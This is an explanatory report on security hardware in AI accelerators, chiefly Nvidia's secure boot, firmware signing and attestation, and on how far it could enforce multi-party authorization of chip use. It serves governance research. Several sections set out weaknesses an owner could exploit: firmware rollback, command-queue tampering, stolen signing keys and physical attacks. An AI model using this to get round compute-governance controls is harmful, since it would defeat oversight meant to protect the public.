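# Security features in current AI chips and how far they could support multi-party control

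## What a chip would need in order to obey several keyholders

AI accelerators are chips built to train and run AI models. The best-known examples are Nvidia's data-center GPUs (graphics processing units) and Google's TPUs (tensor processing units). These chips already contain security hardware that, depending on the chip, can check that low-level software comes from an approved source, identify the chip with a secret key, and keep a customer's data encrypted. Manufacturers added these features mainly to protect the chips' owners and customers from outsiders and from one another. Researchers have since asked whether the same features could limit what the owner does with the chips.

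Multi-party authorization is a rule that a chip works only with valid signatures from a set number of independent parties, the keyholders. Suppose a company runs a data center with 20,000 accelerators, and a national regulator, an independent auditor and an international agency each hold a key. Every week the company asks for permission to run the chips for another week. If at least two of the three sign, the chips keep running; otherwise they stop when the current permission expires.

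Requiring several keyholders to approve the use of computing power would prevent anyone from using it alone. An executive who wanted to train a dangerous model in secret would need outside approval, and so would an official who took over the building. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) compared the idea to permissive action links, the locks that keep a nuclear weapon unusable until several authorized people act together. They called it speculative and perhaps justified only in extreme scenarios, and noted that it could concentrate power as well as spread it, since every party with a veto could block useful work.

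Proposals differ on what the keyholders would sign. In the proposals by Sastry and colleagues and by Belfield (2025, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*), keyholders approve a particular workload, such as one large training run. That gives them fine control, but they have to learn enough about the run to judge it, and developers guard those details as trade secrets. The chip also needs a way to check that the work it receives is the work they approved. A simpler option is an operating license, a signed message that permits one chip to do a limited amount of work of any kind. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) suggests that all or a majority of some set of governments could sign such licenses.

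Nobody appears to have built either version for AI chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rated 20 mechanisms on a four-step readiness scale and put multi-party control of training runs on the lowest step, "speculative", with no prototype as of April 2026. The open questions included how to manage the keys, who chooses the keyholders, and what happens when a keyholder does not respond.

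### Hashes, keys and signatures

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, often 256 bits, called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one character gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody can feasibly find two files that share a hash, so a hash can stand in for a large piece of software.

Digital signatures rely on a pair of mathematically linked numbers. The signer keeps one, the private key, secret and publishes the other, the public key. Working out the private key from the public one would take an impractical amount of computation. To sign a message, the signer computes its hash and combines that with the private key. Anyone who has the message, the signature and the public key can then check that the holder of the private key signed exactly that message. Petrie (2025) pointed out in *Embedded Off-Switches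 for AI Compute* that a chip needs only public keys to check licenses, so it holds no secret that a thief could use to forge licenses.

In an m-of-n scheme, n parties hold keys and any m of them can give approval. An attacker who steals m − 1 keys still cannot give approval, and the system keeps working if n − m keyholders refuse or disappear. A two-of-three scheme tolerates one theft and one refusal, while a three-of-three scheme tolerates two thefts but no refusals. If a thief had a 5% chance of getting any given key, and the three attempts were independent, the chance of getting at least two would be about 0.7%. But three bodies that answer to the same government, or store their keys in the same model of device, are less independent and may offer little more protection than one.

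*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024), an earlier paper by Petrie, proposed this kind of approval as protection against leaked keys. If one regulator signed licenses alone and its private key leaked, chip owners could write their own licenses, so the paper suggested requiring several regulators, or a fraction such as two-thirds of them, to sign each one.

### How an accelerator sits in a server

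An accelerator depends on an ordinary processor in the same server, the host CPU, which runs the operating system. A host program called the driver sends work to the accelerator and collects the results, usually over a standard connection called PCIe. Faster links, such as Nvidia's NVLink, connect accelerators to each other, and network cards connect servers. The accelerator also has firmware, the low-level software that starts and manages the chip. On an Nvidia GPU, part of the firmware comes from a memory chip on the circuit board and part from the driver.

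In this arrangement, the accelerator typically has no outside connection that bypasses the operator's equipment, so a license from the keyholders would arrive through the operator's network and host. The operator could delay the license, discard it, resend an old one, or cut the power at a chosen moment, but could not forge a new license without the private keys.

### The owner as the adversary

The threat model (the attackers a system has to withstand and what they can do) is unusual here because the adversary may own the building, hold the chips and employ the administrators. Most commercial chip security guards against other people, such as a remote hacker or a malicious tenant (a customer who rents time on the machines). Confidential computing also tries to keep a tenant's data private from the cloud operator, but it generally does not try to stop sophisticated physical attacks.

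Chip security usually assumes that the owner is honest. When chips are used to verify responsible AI development, however, "the users themselves could be attackers" (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, 2025). *Secure, Governable Chips* (CNAS, 2024) found that commercial versions of the relevant technologies typically do not protect against a well-resourced attacker with physical access. It mentioned two kinds of chips that do restrict their owners. iPhone chips block unauthorized apps, and some security chips help prevent cheating in multiplayer games, though a cheating gamer has a much smaller budget than a company or a state.

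How much protection a chip needs depends on the adversary. CNAS distinguished three settings. In a minimally adversarial setting, attackers spend little and strongly want to avoid discovery. In a covertly adversarial one, they spend heavily but still want to stay hidden. In an openly adversarial one, they spend heavily and do not care whether they are discovered. A listed company under a domestic regulator probably belongs near the first setting, and a state that has withdrawn from a treaty belongs in the third.

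The number of chips an attacker must compromise also matters. Petrie aimed to stop the unauthorized use of 10,000 or more chips, with a secret billion-dollar project as the main adversary and a nation-state as a more ambitious test. Losing a handful of chips would not defeat that goal. Ansari similarly argued that a state laboratory could open and rewire individual chips but could not do so economically for thousands, and worried more about a backdoor inserted during design or manufacture. This argument holds only for attacks that must be repeated on every chip. Once attackers find a firmware flaw, they may be able to exploit it on all the chips with almost no extra effort.

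With several keyholders, the design must guard against more parties. One keyholder may be corrupt, and the manufacturer may have its own interests or receive a secret order from its government. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) observed that current trusted execution environments (TEEs), the hardware-isolated areas on which confidential computing depends, rely on the manufacturer being honest. Owners need protection too. Petrie required that the locking circuits give nobody a way to block legitimate use, copy data out of the chip or alter its computations. Similar concerns arose in the 1990s, when the US National Security Agency developed the Clipper chip, which gave government agencies a built-in way to listen to encrypted calls. O'Gara and colleagues recounted that objections over privacy and weaknesses in the technology helped keep it from wide adoption.

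### Seven requirements

Given an adversary of this kind, a chip that answers to several keyholders would have to meet seven requirements.

1. Nobody can copy the chip's identity. In practice the chip holds a private key that no one can read out, and a registry lists the matching public key. O'Gara and colleagues preferred that the chip generate the pair itself, so that no outside copy ever exists. An owner who extracted the key could load it onto another chip, perhaps in another country, and have that chip answer in place of the registered one.

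2. The owner cannot replace the firmware. If firmware counts the work and checks the licenses, an owner who could load different firmware would simply leave those steps out. The usual defense is secure boot, a start-up process that runs only firmware carrying a valid signature from an approved key. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) made it a precondition for all of its on-chip verification methods. The owner must also be unable to reinstall an older signed version that has a known flaw.

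3. The chip stops by default. A "stop" command is of little use, because the owner controls what reaches the chip and can block it. Petrie and colleagues concluded that the only reliable remote off-switch is a permission that expires. In the design by Petrie, an allowance starts at zero when the power comes on, rises with each valid license and falls with each operation, and the circuits halt when it reaches zero. The price is that a network failure can stop lawful work. Petrie therefore suggested licenses that last for days, with satellite links or hand-carried storage devices as a fallback.

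4. The chip itself checks the signatures of several keyholders. If the host did the checking, the owner could rewrite the check. The keyholders' public keys must sit in memory that the owner cannot alter, or the owner could substitute others. There is a shortcut, known as a threshold signature, in which the keyholders jointly produce one ordinary signature and the chip checks it against one public key. This needs less from the chip, but the chip then has no way to tell whether several parties really share the private key or one party holds all of it.

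5. Licenses expire, and nobody can use them twice. Each license needs to name one device, or the owner could unlock a thousand chips with it. To prevent reuse on the same chip, the license can carry a serial number that must always rise, which requires a counter that survives a power cut. Alternatively the chip can issue a nonce, a fresh random number that the keyholders must include in what they sign. With 128-bit nonces, the figures in Petrie put the chance of a repeat that would revive an old license below one in 10²⁵, for a million chips renewing twice a day over five years. Expiry can depend on the amount of work done or on the date. O'Gara and colleagues noted that a clock on the chip would keep owners from stockpiling licenses and spending them all at once.

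6. The chip resists physical tampering. An attacker with the chip on a bench can disturb its voltage so that it skips a check, infer a key from its power consumption, or edit its wiring with a focused ion beam. O'Gara and colleagues called a measure tamper-proof if no relevant attacker can afford to defeat it, tamper-resistant if it prices out some attackers but not all, and tamper-evident if an inspector can quickly see that someone has tried. Smart cards and similar devices have such protections, but AI accelerators draw hundreds of watts and need heavy cooling, which makes it hard to seal them inside a protective enclosure.

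7. No single party, the manufacturer included, can change the rules alone. A flawless two-of-three check is worth little if the manufacturer can sign new firmware that skips it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* noted that the hardware vendor is typically the party that approves what secure boot will run. O'Gara and colleagues suggested instead that chips could reject any update to the mechanism that lacks the agreement of several international parties. The same rule would have to cover replacing a keyholder, because anyone who could swap two of the three public keys would control the chip.

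### Detecting, proving and preventing

Security features can help with three jobs. One is detection, which means noticing that a chip is being used in a certain way, for example from a data center's power consumption or a cloud company's billing records. Detection does not need the owner's cooperation, but the evidence is often ambiguous. Ansari noted that power readings alone are not enough to tell AI training from a climate simulation.

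Proving means that the owner shows some fact about the chips to an outsider who does not rely on the owner's word. The main tool is attestation, in which a chip sends a remote party a signed report identifying the device and the firmware it runs. Petrie and colleagues expected that, with further development, chips would be able to prove statements such as "this model was trained with less than X total FLOP" (floating-point operations, the usual measure of computation) without revealing the exact figure or anything else about the model. An owner can still decline to prove anything, and somebody then has to decide how to respond.

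Prevention means the chip does not perform the forbidden work at all. Multi-party authorization is a form of prevention, and it requires more of the hardware than proof does. Proof depends mostly on the identity key, the firmware and the physical protection, and tamper-evidence may be enough if inspectors visit from time to time, as CNAS suggested. For prevention, evidence of tampering can come too late, because the owner may have finished the training run before the inspector arrives. Petrie and colleagues thought that enforced rules could be more secure and more private than a system that finds and punishes violators. They also warned that whoever sets those rules can exert great power over the chips with very few resources, which makes the seventh requirement as important as the other six.

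## Secure boot and firmware signing on Nvidia GPUs

Nvidia's data-center GPUs have secure boot, which allows them to start only with firmware that Nvidia has signed. This mainly protects customers from corrupted or malicious firmware, but it also stops owners from changing the firmware for other reasons.

Among Nvidia's GPUs, the H100, announced in 2022, has the best-documented secure boot process. It belongs to the Hopper generation, which came after Volta, Turing and Ampere and before Blackwell and Rubin. Even so, Nvidia has published little more than an outline of the process, and most of the firmware is closed. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) reconstructed much of it by intercepting exchanges between the driver and the chip and comparing them with Nvidia's patents. Linux driver developers have documented other parts.

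### From power-on to a working H100

An H100 contains several small processors that manage the chip and do none of the AI arithmetic. The Foundation Security Processor (FSP) checks firmware at start-up. The GPU System Processor (GSP) sets up the chip and manages its resources. Many boards also carry an external controller, a security chip beside the GPU. On such a board, start-up goes roughly as follows.

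1. The external controller starts first. It checks the firmware in the board's flash memory, and the GPU can start from that memory only if the check succeeds.
2. The FSP starts from its boot ROM, read-only code that Nvidia fixes in the silicon during manufacturing. This code checks the FSP's firmware a second time before running it.
3. The driver on the host sends the FSP the location of a small program for the GSP, together with a hash, a public key and a signature. The FSP copies the program, checks the signature and then lets the program run.
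4. The small program copies the GSP's main firmware into the GPU's memory, checks it and starts it.
5. The main firmware prepares the GPU for work. Another processor, SEC2, also starts, and handles security tasks for confidential computing.

An Nvidia engineer gave this order of processors in a 2024 forum thread, *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller physically the same thing?* The details of the driver's message come from the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*. Copying the files before checking them (steps 3 and 4) matters because the originals sit in host memory, where an operator could otherwise swap them after they had passed the check. According to the Nvidia white paper *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023), the hardware blocks any change to the loaded firmware until the next reset.

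The signature in step 3 uses RSA, a common public-key method, with a key of about 3,000 bits. The public key arrives in the same message as the signature. Anyone can generate a key pair and sign a file, so the check would be worthless if the FSP accepted whatever key the driver supplied. Presumably the FSP compares the key with a reference value stored in the chip, which is a common design, but the Linux documentation does not describe that comparison. The reference value would then determine whose firmware the GPU accepts. For several parties to share control of the firmware, a chip would need to store a value for each of them, or one value for a key that they control jointly.

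If the external controller rejects the contents of the flash memory, it does not let the GPU start from them. If the FSP rejects the GSP's firmware, the firmware does not run and the driver receives an error message. The rest of the server can keep running, but the GPU cannot do its normal work without that firmware. These checks all depend on the boot ROM, which nobody can repair after manufacture. Researchers have found an unpatchable flaw in the boot code of an earlier Nvidia chip, the Tegra X1.

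The server has its own secure boot, which checks the operating system and its drivers, and the owner can switch it off. Dell's support article *PowerEdge* advised customers to switch it off on one H100 server because it was blocking an update to the GPU's external controller. The GPU has a different check for its own firmware, and Nertney wrote that the GPU will "always run only authenticated and uncorrupted firmware."

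### The root of trust on the die and the external controller

The H100 has two components that could count as its root of trust. The FSP is part of the GPU die, the piece of silicon that does the computing. The external controller is a separate chip, which Gu and colleagues identified as the CEC1736 from the company Microchip. Nvidia's engineer considered the external controller more fundamental because it starts first. The FSP can check firmware by itself, but the engineer explained that the controller manages the flash memory and its updates, so it makes sense for the same chip to check the memory's contents. The controller can also report on the firmware through a management connection that bypasses the host's operating system.

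Nvidia's product brief for the A16 (2023) gives the clearest comparison of security with and without an external controller, because Nvidia sells this Ampere board in both versions. In both, the GPU chip provides secure boot, secure firmware updates and protection against rollback to older firmware. Only the external controller can revoke a signing key or attest to the firmware. A buyer has to check the part number, or query the board with Nvidia's software, to find out which version it is.

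Nvidia (2022) listed secure boot with the external controller as a feature of the standard H100 plug-in card, and Nvidia (2024) listed it for a later card, the H100 NVL. The file name of the update that Dell described links the CEC1736 to the SXM5 version, which Nvidia sells for large AI servers. But the engineer used the phrase "if present," so some boards may lack the controller.

The root of trust on the die is probably more valuable against a hostile owner than the external one. An owner with a soldering iron can reach a separate chip and its wiring much more easily than circuits inside the GPU. An owner who replaced the external controller would still face the second check, in the FSP's boot ROM. Any function that only the external controller performs is therefore easier to attack.

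### What each generation added

Nvidia and Nertney have both outlined how these features developed. The table shows the main additions they described.

| Generation | Example | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| Volta | V100 | Authentication of the start-up firmware |
| Turing | T4 | Encryption of the firmware |
| Ampere | A16 | External controller that checks for revoked firmware |
| Hopper | H100 | New root of trust on the die, measured boot, confidential computing |

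Nvidia also added countermeasures against fault injection, the technique of disturbing a chip so that it skips a check. It said only that they date from the Turing and Ampere generations and did not explain how they work.

On Volta, Nvidia used AES, a cipher in which the same secret key is used to approve firmware and to check it, so an attacker who extracted the key from a chip could forge firmware. The H100 avoids this problem by using RSA in step 3, because the key needed for checking is public and cannot create signatures.

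Nvidia encrypts the firmware to make it harder for attackers to search for flaws, but this also makes it harder for outside auditors to inspect. If a regulator and an international agency relied on a license check in the firmware, they would want to read the code and confirm that the chips run it. At present, they would need Nvidia's cooperation to begin.

Nvidia's brief for the A16, an Ampere GPU, describes a primary root of trust within the GPU chip, although Nvidia lists this feature as new with Hopper, the next generation. The Linux kernel documentation's *Falcon (FAst Logic Controller)* shows how the Ampere version worked. A boot ROM on SEC2 checked a highly privileged program, and that program checked the GSP's main firmware. The driver had to extract several pieces of code and manage each stage. Hopper moved the first checks to a dedicated processor, the FSP, and reduced the driver's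 part to a single exchange of messages. Hopper also introduced measured boot, which records a hash of each piece of firmware so that the GPU can report it later.

Blackwell seems to work in much the same way. The Linux documentation gives one boot sequence for both Hopper and Blackwell, with no role for SEC2. However, Gu and colleagues found signs in Nvidia's driver that SEC2 can also start the GSP on Blackwell, as the FSP does on Hopper. They took this to suggest that Nvidia is moving early security functions to SEC2. The external controller also remains. *Version 25.02.6*, Nvidia's release notes for a server with eight Blackwell GPUs, lists firmware for an external root of trust on the GPU tray.

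Much less information is public about Rubin. The software company Red Hat (2026) called it the third generation of Nvidia GPUs to support confidential computing. Confidential computing depends on secure boot and measured boot, so Rubin presumably has both, but that does not establish which processor starts first or which keys it uses.

### Rollback protection and revocation

A signature stays valid after someone finds a flaw in the signed firmware, so signature checks alone cannot block a flawed old version. Rollback protection blocks it by storing a minimum version number that can only go up.

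Suppose each firmware release carries a security number, and the chip has a row of eight fuses. The number of fuses set is the lowest security number the chip accepts. A new chip has one fuse set. Releases 1.0 and 1.1 have security number 1. Someone then discovers a serious flaw in both, and the manufacturer fixes it in release 1.2, which has security number 2. After the owner installs 1.2, the chip sets a second fuse.

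| Release | Security number | Runs with one fuse set | Runs with two fuses set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 | Yes | No |
| 1.1 | 1 | Yes | No |
| 1.2 (fixes the flaw) | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| 1.3 (adds a feature) | 2 | Yes | Yes |

The owner can still go back from 1.3 to 1.2, which is useful if the new feature causes trouble. But versions 1.0 and 1.1 will never run on that chip again, although their signatures remain valid. Fuses suit this purpose because nobody can reset them, whereas an attacker might rewrite a number in ordinary memory. But fuses run out, and with eight of them this chip can raise its minimum version only seven times.

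Nvidia lists rollback protection among the functions of the H100's external controller but does not explain how the controller stores the minimum allowed firmware version. Nvidia's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* states that customers who use confidential computing on Hopper servers and have installed firmware 1.8.0 or later are "not supported" in returning to 1.7.1 or earlier. This could mean that the hardware refuses the older version or only that Nvidia will not help if something goes wrong.

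Hopper GPUs can set fuses after they leave the factory. Nvidia uses these fuses to switch off faulty memory channels permanently, so that a GPU with a small defect can stay in service. The repair changes the measurements that the GPU reports about itself, and some older drivers treated the change as a sign of tampering.

The protection has a large gap when the owner is the adversary, because the minimum firmware version rises only when someone installs an update. Petrie pointed out that a chip last updated before a fix could keep running the flawed version indefinitely. An owner who wanted to exploit the flaw would keep the old firmware. Petrie proposed having the chip attest to its stored minimum version, so that an outsider could check that the owner had updated it. A regulator could then refuse further licenses to chips that had fallen behind, though this would work only if the flaw did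 not let the owner skip the license check.

A second gap may be that rollback protection doesn't cover the GSP's firmware. The H100's external controller checks the firmware in flash memory, but the GSP's firmware comes with the driver, and the host supplies it at every start. Gu and colleagues noted that this makes the GSP's firmware easy to update. It could also make it easy to downgrade, since an owner can install an older driver. The Linux documentation describes how the FSP checks the signature on the GSP's first program but mentions no minimum version. If license checks ran on the GSP, Nvidia would have to show that rollback protection also covers this firmware.

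Revoking a key is more drastic than raising the minimum firmware version, because the chip then rejects everything signed with that key, whatever its version number. A manufacturer would do this if the key leaked. For revocation to work, the chip must already trust a replacement key or have a secure way to receive one. Nvidia lists no way to revoke a key on A16 boards without the external controller, so a leaked key could remain usable for the life of the board.

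### How signing already limits owners

Outside developers built Nouveau, an open-source Linux driver for Nvidia GPUs, largely by reverse engineering. They owned their graphics cards and fully controlled the computers around them, but from 2014 on they could not write all the firmware the cards needed.

Courbot, who wrote Linux code to support the system, explained that firmware for some essential processors on Nvidia GPUs needed the company's signature starting with the GM200 family, part of the Maxwell generation. A signed loader program copies the firmware into a protected area of memory, checks the signatures and only then gives the firmware access to privileged controls. Nvidia's own account of its firmware security begins with Volta, a later generation, so signing has limited what owners can do with their GPUs for longer than that account suggests.

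Nvidia did not release signed firmware that would let Nouveau raise the clock speeds of these cards, so the cards stayed at their low startup speed. Many owners who wanted an open-source driver therefore got a fraction of the performance they had paid for. Years later, Nouveau gained support on Turing and newer GPUs for the GSP firmware that Nvidia supplies with its own driver. That firmware can manage clock speeds, but it is still closed-source and signed by Nvidia.

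For multi-party control, this is encouraging evidence that signed firmware can keep technically skilled owners from using their own hardware. It is weaker evidence that signed firmware would stop a determined attacker, because the Nouveau developers wanted a driver that ordinary people could install and had little reason to spend millions of dollars on breaking individual chips. A government that wanted to remove a license requirement from 10,000 accelerators would have far more money and would not need to publish its method.

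The FSP can also control functions of the GPU without new firmware. According to the Linux documentation, it manages configuration settings that include confidential computing mode and the NVLink connections between GPUs. Each setting has a value for the current session and a stored value for later starts. An operating license would need similar control, except that the owner must not be able to change the setting.

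### Who can sign

Only Nvidia can sign firmware for its GPUs. Nertney stated this rule for Hopper, and *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) extends it to Blackwell. A GPU's owner cannot run firmware that Nvidia has not signed, and Nvidia does not need anyone else's approval for the firmware it signs.

Under this arrangement, Nvidia could introduce a license requirement fairly easily, since it could write and sign the necessary update itself. It could remove the requirement just as easily, by choice or under a US government order, by signing a version without the license check. To prevent that, the hardware would have to require a second signature on the firmware itself, as the open design Caliptra can.

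Nvidia has disclosed little about the keys that give it this power. The Linux documentation gives the type and size of the key used in one boot step. A firmware file for Nvidia's GB200 systems, which use Blackwell GPUs, has "prod-signed" in its name, which suggests that Nvidia uses different keys for products and for development. Outsiders do not know how many firmware keys Nvidia has, where it stores them, or how many employees must agree before anyone can use one. The number of employees who must agree matters because a dishonest employee could do as much damage as someone who stole a key. Petrie noted that an attacker might get an employee to insert a backdoor or create a modified version of the firmware, and the result would carry a genuine signature.

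In February 2022, the extortion group Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia's network, stole internal data and published part of it, including two code-signing certificates with their private keys. Nvidia had used these to sign drivers and other programs for Windows, so that Windows could confirm where the software came from. The certificates had expired in 2014 and 2018, but Windows still accepted some drivers signed with them, and criminals soon used them to pass off malware as Nvidia software. The stolen keys were for signing software on the host computer, not GPU firmware, and no public evidence shows that Lapsus$ obtained the firmware-signing keys.

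A stolen firmware signing key would be much worse for any licensing scheme. Whoever had it could sign firmware without a license check, and every GPU that trusted the key would run it. Nvidia could try to revoke the key on boards that allow this, but it would presumably have to deliver the revocation to each board as an update. An owner who planned to use the forged firmware would have a strong reason not to install that update.

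## How a GPU proves its identity and state

Secure boot controls which firmware a GPU runs, but a remote regulator cannot see whether the check took place. Attestation lets the regulator see the result through a signed report from the GPU on its identity and firmware. Nvidia built this feature so that customers who rent GPUs in the cloud can confirm they have reached a genuine Nvidia chip before they send private data. Keyholders could use it to find out which chip a license request comes from and whether that chip's firmware still contains the license check.

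### The fused key and its certificates

Nvidia burns a unique private key into the fuses of each H100. According to Nertney, the company keeps the matching public key and destroys all other copies of the private key during manufacturing. Outsiders have to trust that it does, and anyone who kept a copy could imitate the chip in software. O'Gara and colleagues preferred a chip that generates its own key, which would avoid this problem.

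A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular device or organization. Gu and colleagues found that an H100 proves its identity with a chain of five certificates. The private key paired with each certificate's public key signs the certificate above it in this table.

| Certificate | What its key is for | Where the verifier gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation | Signs the GPU's reports | GPU |
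| Device identity | Identifies one GPU (the fused key) | GPU |
| Provisioner | Signs the certificates of individual GPUs | Driver |
| Model | Links the provisioner to the root | Driver |
| Root | Anchors the whole chain | The verifier's own copy |

The GPU signs reports with a separate attestation key, not with the fused key itself. It derives the attestation key from its fused secret and measurements (hashes) of certain firmware, and the fused key signs a certificate for it. The GPU derives the attestation key again at every full reset, getting the same key if that firmware is unchanged and a different one otherwise. Altered firmware therefore cannot sign reports with the original firmware's key, as long as it cannot read the fused secret. Nvidia's patents indicate that only SEC2, the GPU's security processor, can access that secret.

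### One attestation, step by step

The exchange follows the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), an industry standard that lets one piece of hardware identify itself to another and agree on encryption keys with it. The SPDM commands that Nvidia's networking devices support include requests for a certificate and for measurements (Nvidia, 2025). For a GPU, the driver sends the requests, and the GSP, the processor that manages the chip, answers them.

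The party that checks the report is called the verifier. It may be a program on the customer's rented machine or a service elsewhere. The accounts by Gu and colleagues and by Nertney give roughly this sequence:

1. The verifier generates a nonce (a fresh random number) of at least 128 bits and sends it to the GPU, so that an operator cannot pass off a saved report as new.
2. The verifier collects the certificates and checks each signature up to the root. It uses its own copy of the root certificate, since a malicious driver could supply a false root with a false chain beneath it.
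3. The verifier asks an Nvidia service whether the company has revoked any of the certificates.
4. The GPU returns its report, signed with the attestation key. The report contains the nonce, 64 measurement records, and data that identifies the versions of the driver and the VBIOS (the firmware in the board's flash memory). The verifier checks the signature and the nonce.
5. The verifier uses those versions to fetch two files of reference values from Nvidia, one for the driver and one for the VBIOS. It checks Nvidia's signatures on these files too.
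6. The verifier compares the measurements with the reference values. If any of them differs from the allowed values, the attestation fails.

If everything matches, the customer can set the GPU to a "ready" state. Nertney and Mandakolathur explained that a GPU in confidential computing mode can't run programs written for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, until it is in this state.

A GPU can pass attestation with outdated firmware. Nvidia also published reference values for older versions, so the measurements of a VBIOS with a known flaw may still match. The verifier would detect the problem only if Nvidia had revoked the old reference file or the verifier's own policy required a newer version.

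Nvidia also offers to check the GPU's report itself, through its cloud-based Remote Attestation Service. The service returns the result in a signed token that expires after a set time. According to Nertney, the server guards against reuse by storing each nonce for 24 hours and rejecting a second request with the same nonce for the same device. Whoever requested the check then applies its own policy to decide whether to let the GPU communicate.

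### Which steps depend on Nvidia

A customer can do most of the checking without Nvidia's cloud verifier. Nvidia's *Attestation using Local Verifier* describes a program that runs on the customer's machine and compares the values, although it still contacts Nvidia for reference values and revocation data. A site with no internet connection needs saved copies of both. Nvidia's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes Trust Outpost, a product that stores them locally, but Nvidia offers it only to organizations that sign an agreement with the company.

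| Task | Possible without Nvidia? |
|---|---|
| Generate a nonce and collect the report | Yes |
| Check the report's signature and the certificate chain | Yes, with a saved root certificate |
| Check for revoked certificates | Only against saved data, which may be out of date |
| Compare measurements with reference values | Yes, with saved reference files |
| Issue Nvidia certificates for new GPUs | No |
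| Publish official reference values for new firmware | No |

The reference values are easy to get but much harder to interpret. According to the wiki of the IETF, an internet standards body, Nvidia distributes them through a public service that covers network cards and switches as well as GPUs. But Nvidia generates the values when it builds each driver and VBIOS, and the files give the measurements generic numbered names. An auditor can therefore confirm that record 12 has the approved value without knowing which component it describes or what that component does.

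Many of the available tools rely on Nvidia's own verifier. Intel's attestation service checks the evidence from an Intel CPU but forwards the GPU's evidence to Nvidia. Trustee, an open-source verifier, also uses Nvidia's service by default when set up according to Nvidia's instructions. Alibaba Cloud's attestation service is a partial exception. It issues its own results for Nvidia GPUs and switches, but one of its checks is whether the signature on the VBIOS reference file is valid.

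Nvidia's *API Documentation* requires a commercial license to include its attestation services or software in a paid service. When Nvidia's cloud verifier checks a GPU, Nvidia also collects the IP address and the GPU's unique identity. A foreign government might object to giving an American company a record of which chips it inspects and when, and would probably prefer to run its own verifier.

### What a report contains and omits

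Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists every item that can appear in an attestation result. Most record the result of a check, such as whether the nonce matched or a certificate had expired. The others describe the GPU. The table compares them with what a regulator might want to know.

| Question | Does the result answer it? |
|---|---|
| Which chip is it? | Yes: hardware model and unique identifier |
| What firmware does it run? | Yes: VBIOS and driver versions, and whether the measurements match |
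| Are secure boot and debugging switched on? | Yes |
| What workload is it running? | No |
| How much computation has it done? | No |
| Who owns or rents it? | No |
| Where is it? | No |
| Which chips is it connected to? | Partly |

An optional item in the latest version of the format gives identifiers for the GPU's connections to NVSwitches, the chips that link GPUs within a server. The switches can also produce attestation reports, so a verifier might be able to work out which GPUs share a server. But the item does not cover the network between servers, and a large training run can use thousands of GPUs across many servers.

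The unique identifier could help show who owns a chip if a separate registry recorded each chip's buyer, though the registry would need an update after every sale. Checking a chip's location requires a different method, such as timing how quickly it answers a signed message. To measure workloads, Nvidia could presumably write firmware that counts operations and reports the total, but the current report format has no field for this.

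The word "driver" in these documents is misleading. In the Nvidia developer forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a user reported that attestation still passed after they loaded a modified driver. A reply explained that the measurements cover the VBIOS, the fuses and the firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU, but not the driver program on the host. Detecting a change to that program requires attestation of the CPU and the software it runs.

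A license check in the driver would be a poor design, because an owner could remove it without changing the GPU's report. A check in the GPU's firmware would be much better, because removing it would change a measurement in that report, if secure boot let the altered firmware run at all.

Attesting the CPU and GPU together closes part of this gap. Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues (2026), from Microsoft, Intel and Nvidia, proposed a common format for these combined results in Microsoft's Azure cloud in their draft *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)*. The combined result depends on both chips, so an attacker who can forge the CPU's evidence can hide a modified driver even when the GPU's report is genuine.

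### Weaknesses in the surrounding system

*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, by Gu and colleagues at IBM and Ohio State University, is the most detailed public account of how attestation fits into the H100's confidential computing mode. The researchers also tested whether someone who controlled the host could read or alter traffic between the driver and the GPU.

Researchers reconstructed how the driver and the GPU derive 44 separate keys from the secret they agree on through SPDM. Six protect traffic with the GSP, six protect traffic with SEC2, and 32 protect the engines that copy data in and out of the GPU's memory.

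The researchers also tested the firewall that hides the GPU's control registers from the host. They read the whole 16-megabyte register space in four-byte steps, about 4.2 million reads. In confidential mode, 99.78% of the reads returned zero, but 1,042 returned other values. Nvidia has not published what most of its registers do, so the researchers could not tell whether the exposed ones were harmless.

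The more serious findings concerned the information that surrounds encrypted messages:

- The driver encrypts the contents of its commands to the GSP but leaves the details of the message queue readable. An attacker on the host can follow the activity, and may be able to reorder, repeat or drop commands by changing the queue's pointers.
- Large transfers between the driver and the GSP take noticeably longer than small ones, so an observer could estimate their size.
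- The signals that SEC2 sends when it finishes erasing memory have no protection, so an attacker could tamper with them.

Gu and colleagues could not assess the path that carries customers' programs, data and model weights, because the CUDA software that manages it is closed-source. They reported all their findings to Nvidia.

None of these findings involves forging a report or extracting the fused key, so they do not break attestation. Still, if keyholders sent licenses to the GSP through the same command queue, an operator might be able to repeat or drop them, which makes single-use licenses and stopping by default more important. The researchers tested only one H100 at a time and excluded sophisticated physical attacks that a hostile owner could attempt, such as opening the chip's package to probe its wiring.

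### Attestation as a basis for multi-party control

Several organizations can independently check the same GPU, because a report is a signed file that anyone with the right certificates and reference values can verify. Each organization should supply or contribute to the nonce, or it would have to trust another organization's claim that the report was fresh. Three keyholders could each request a report with their own nonce, or each could contribute a random number and use a hash of all three as a shared nonce. Neither method requires changing the chip.

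Attestation alone does not prevent anyone from using a GPU, and a failed check does not switch it off. The customer controls Nvidia's "ready" state, which Nvidia designed to protect the customer's own data, so it does not restrain the customer. An owner can also leave confidential mode off and run programs without attestation.

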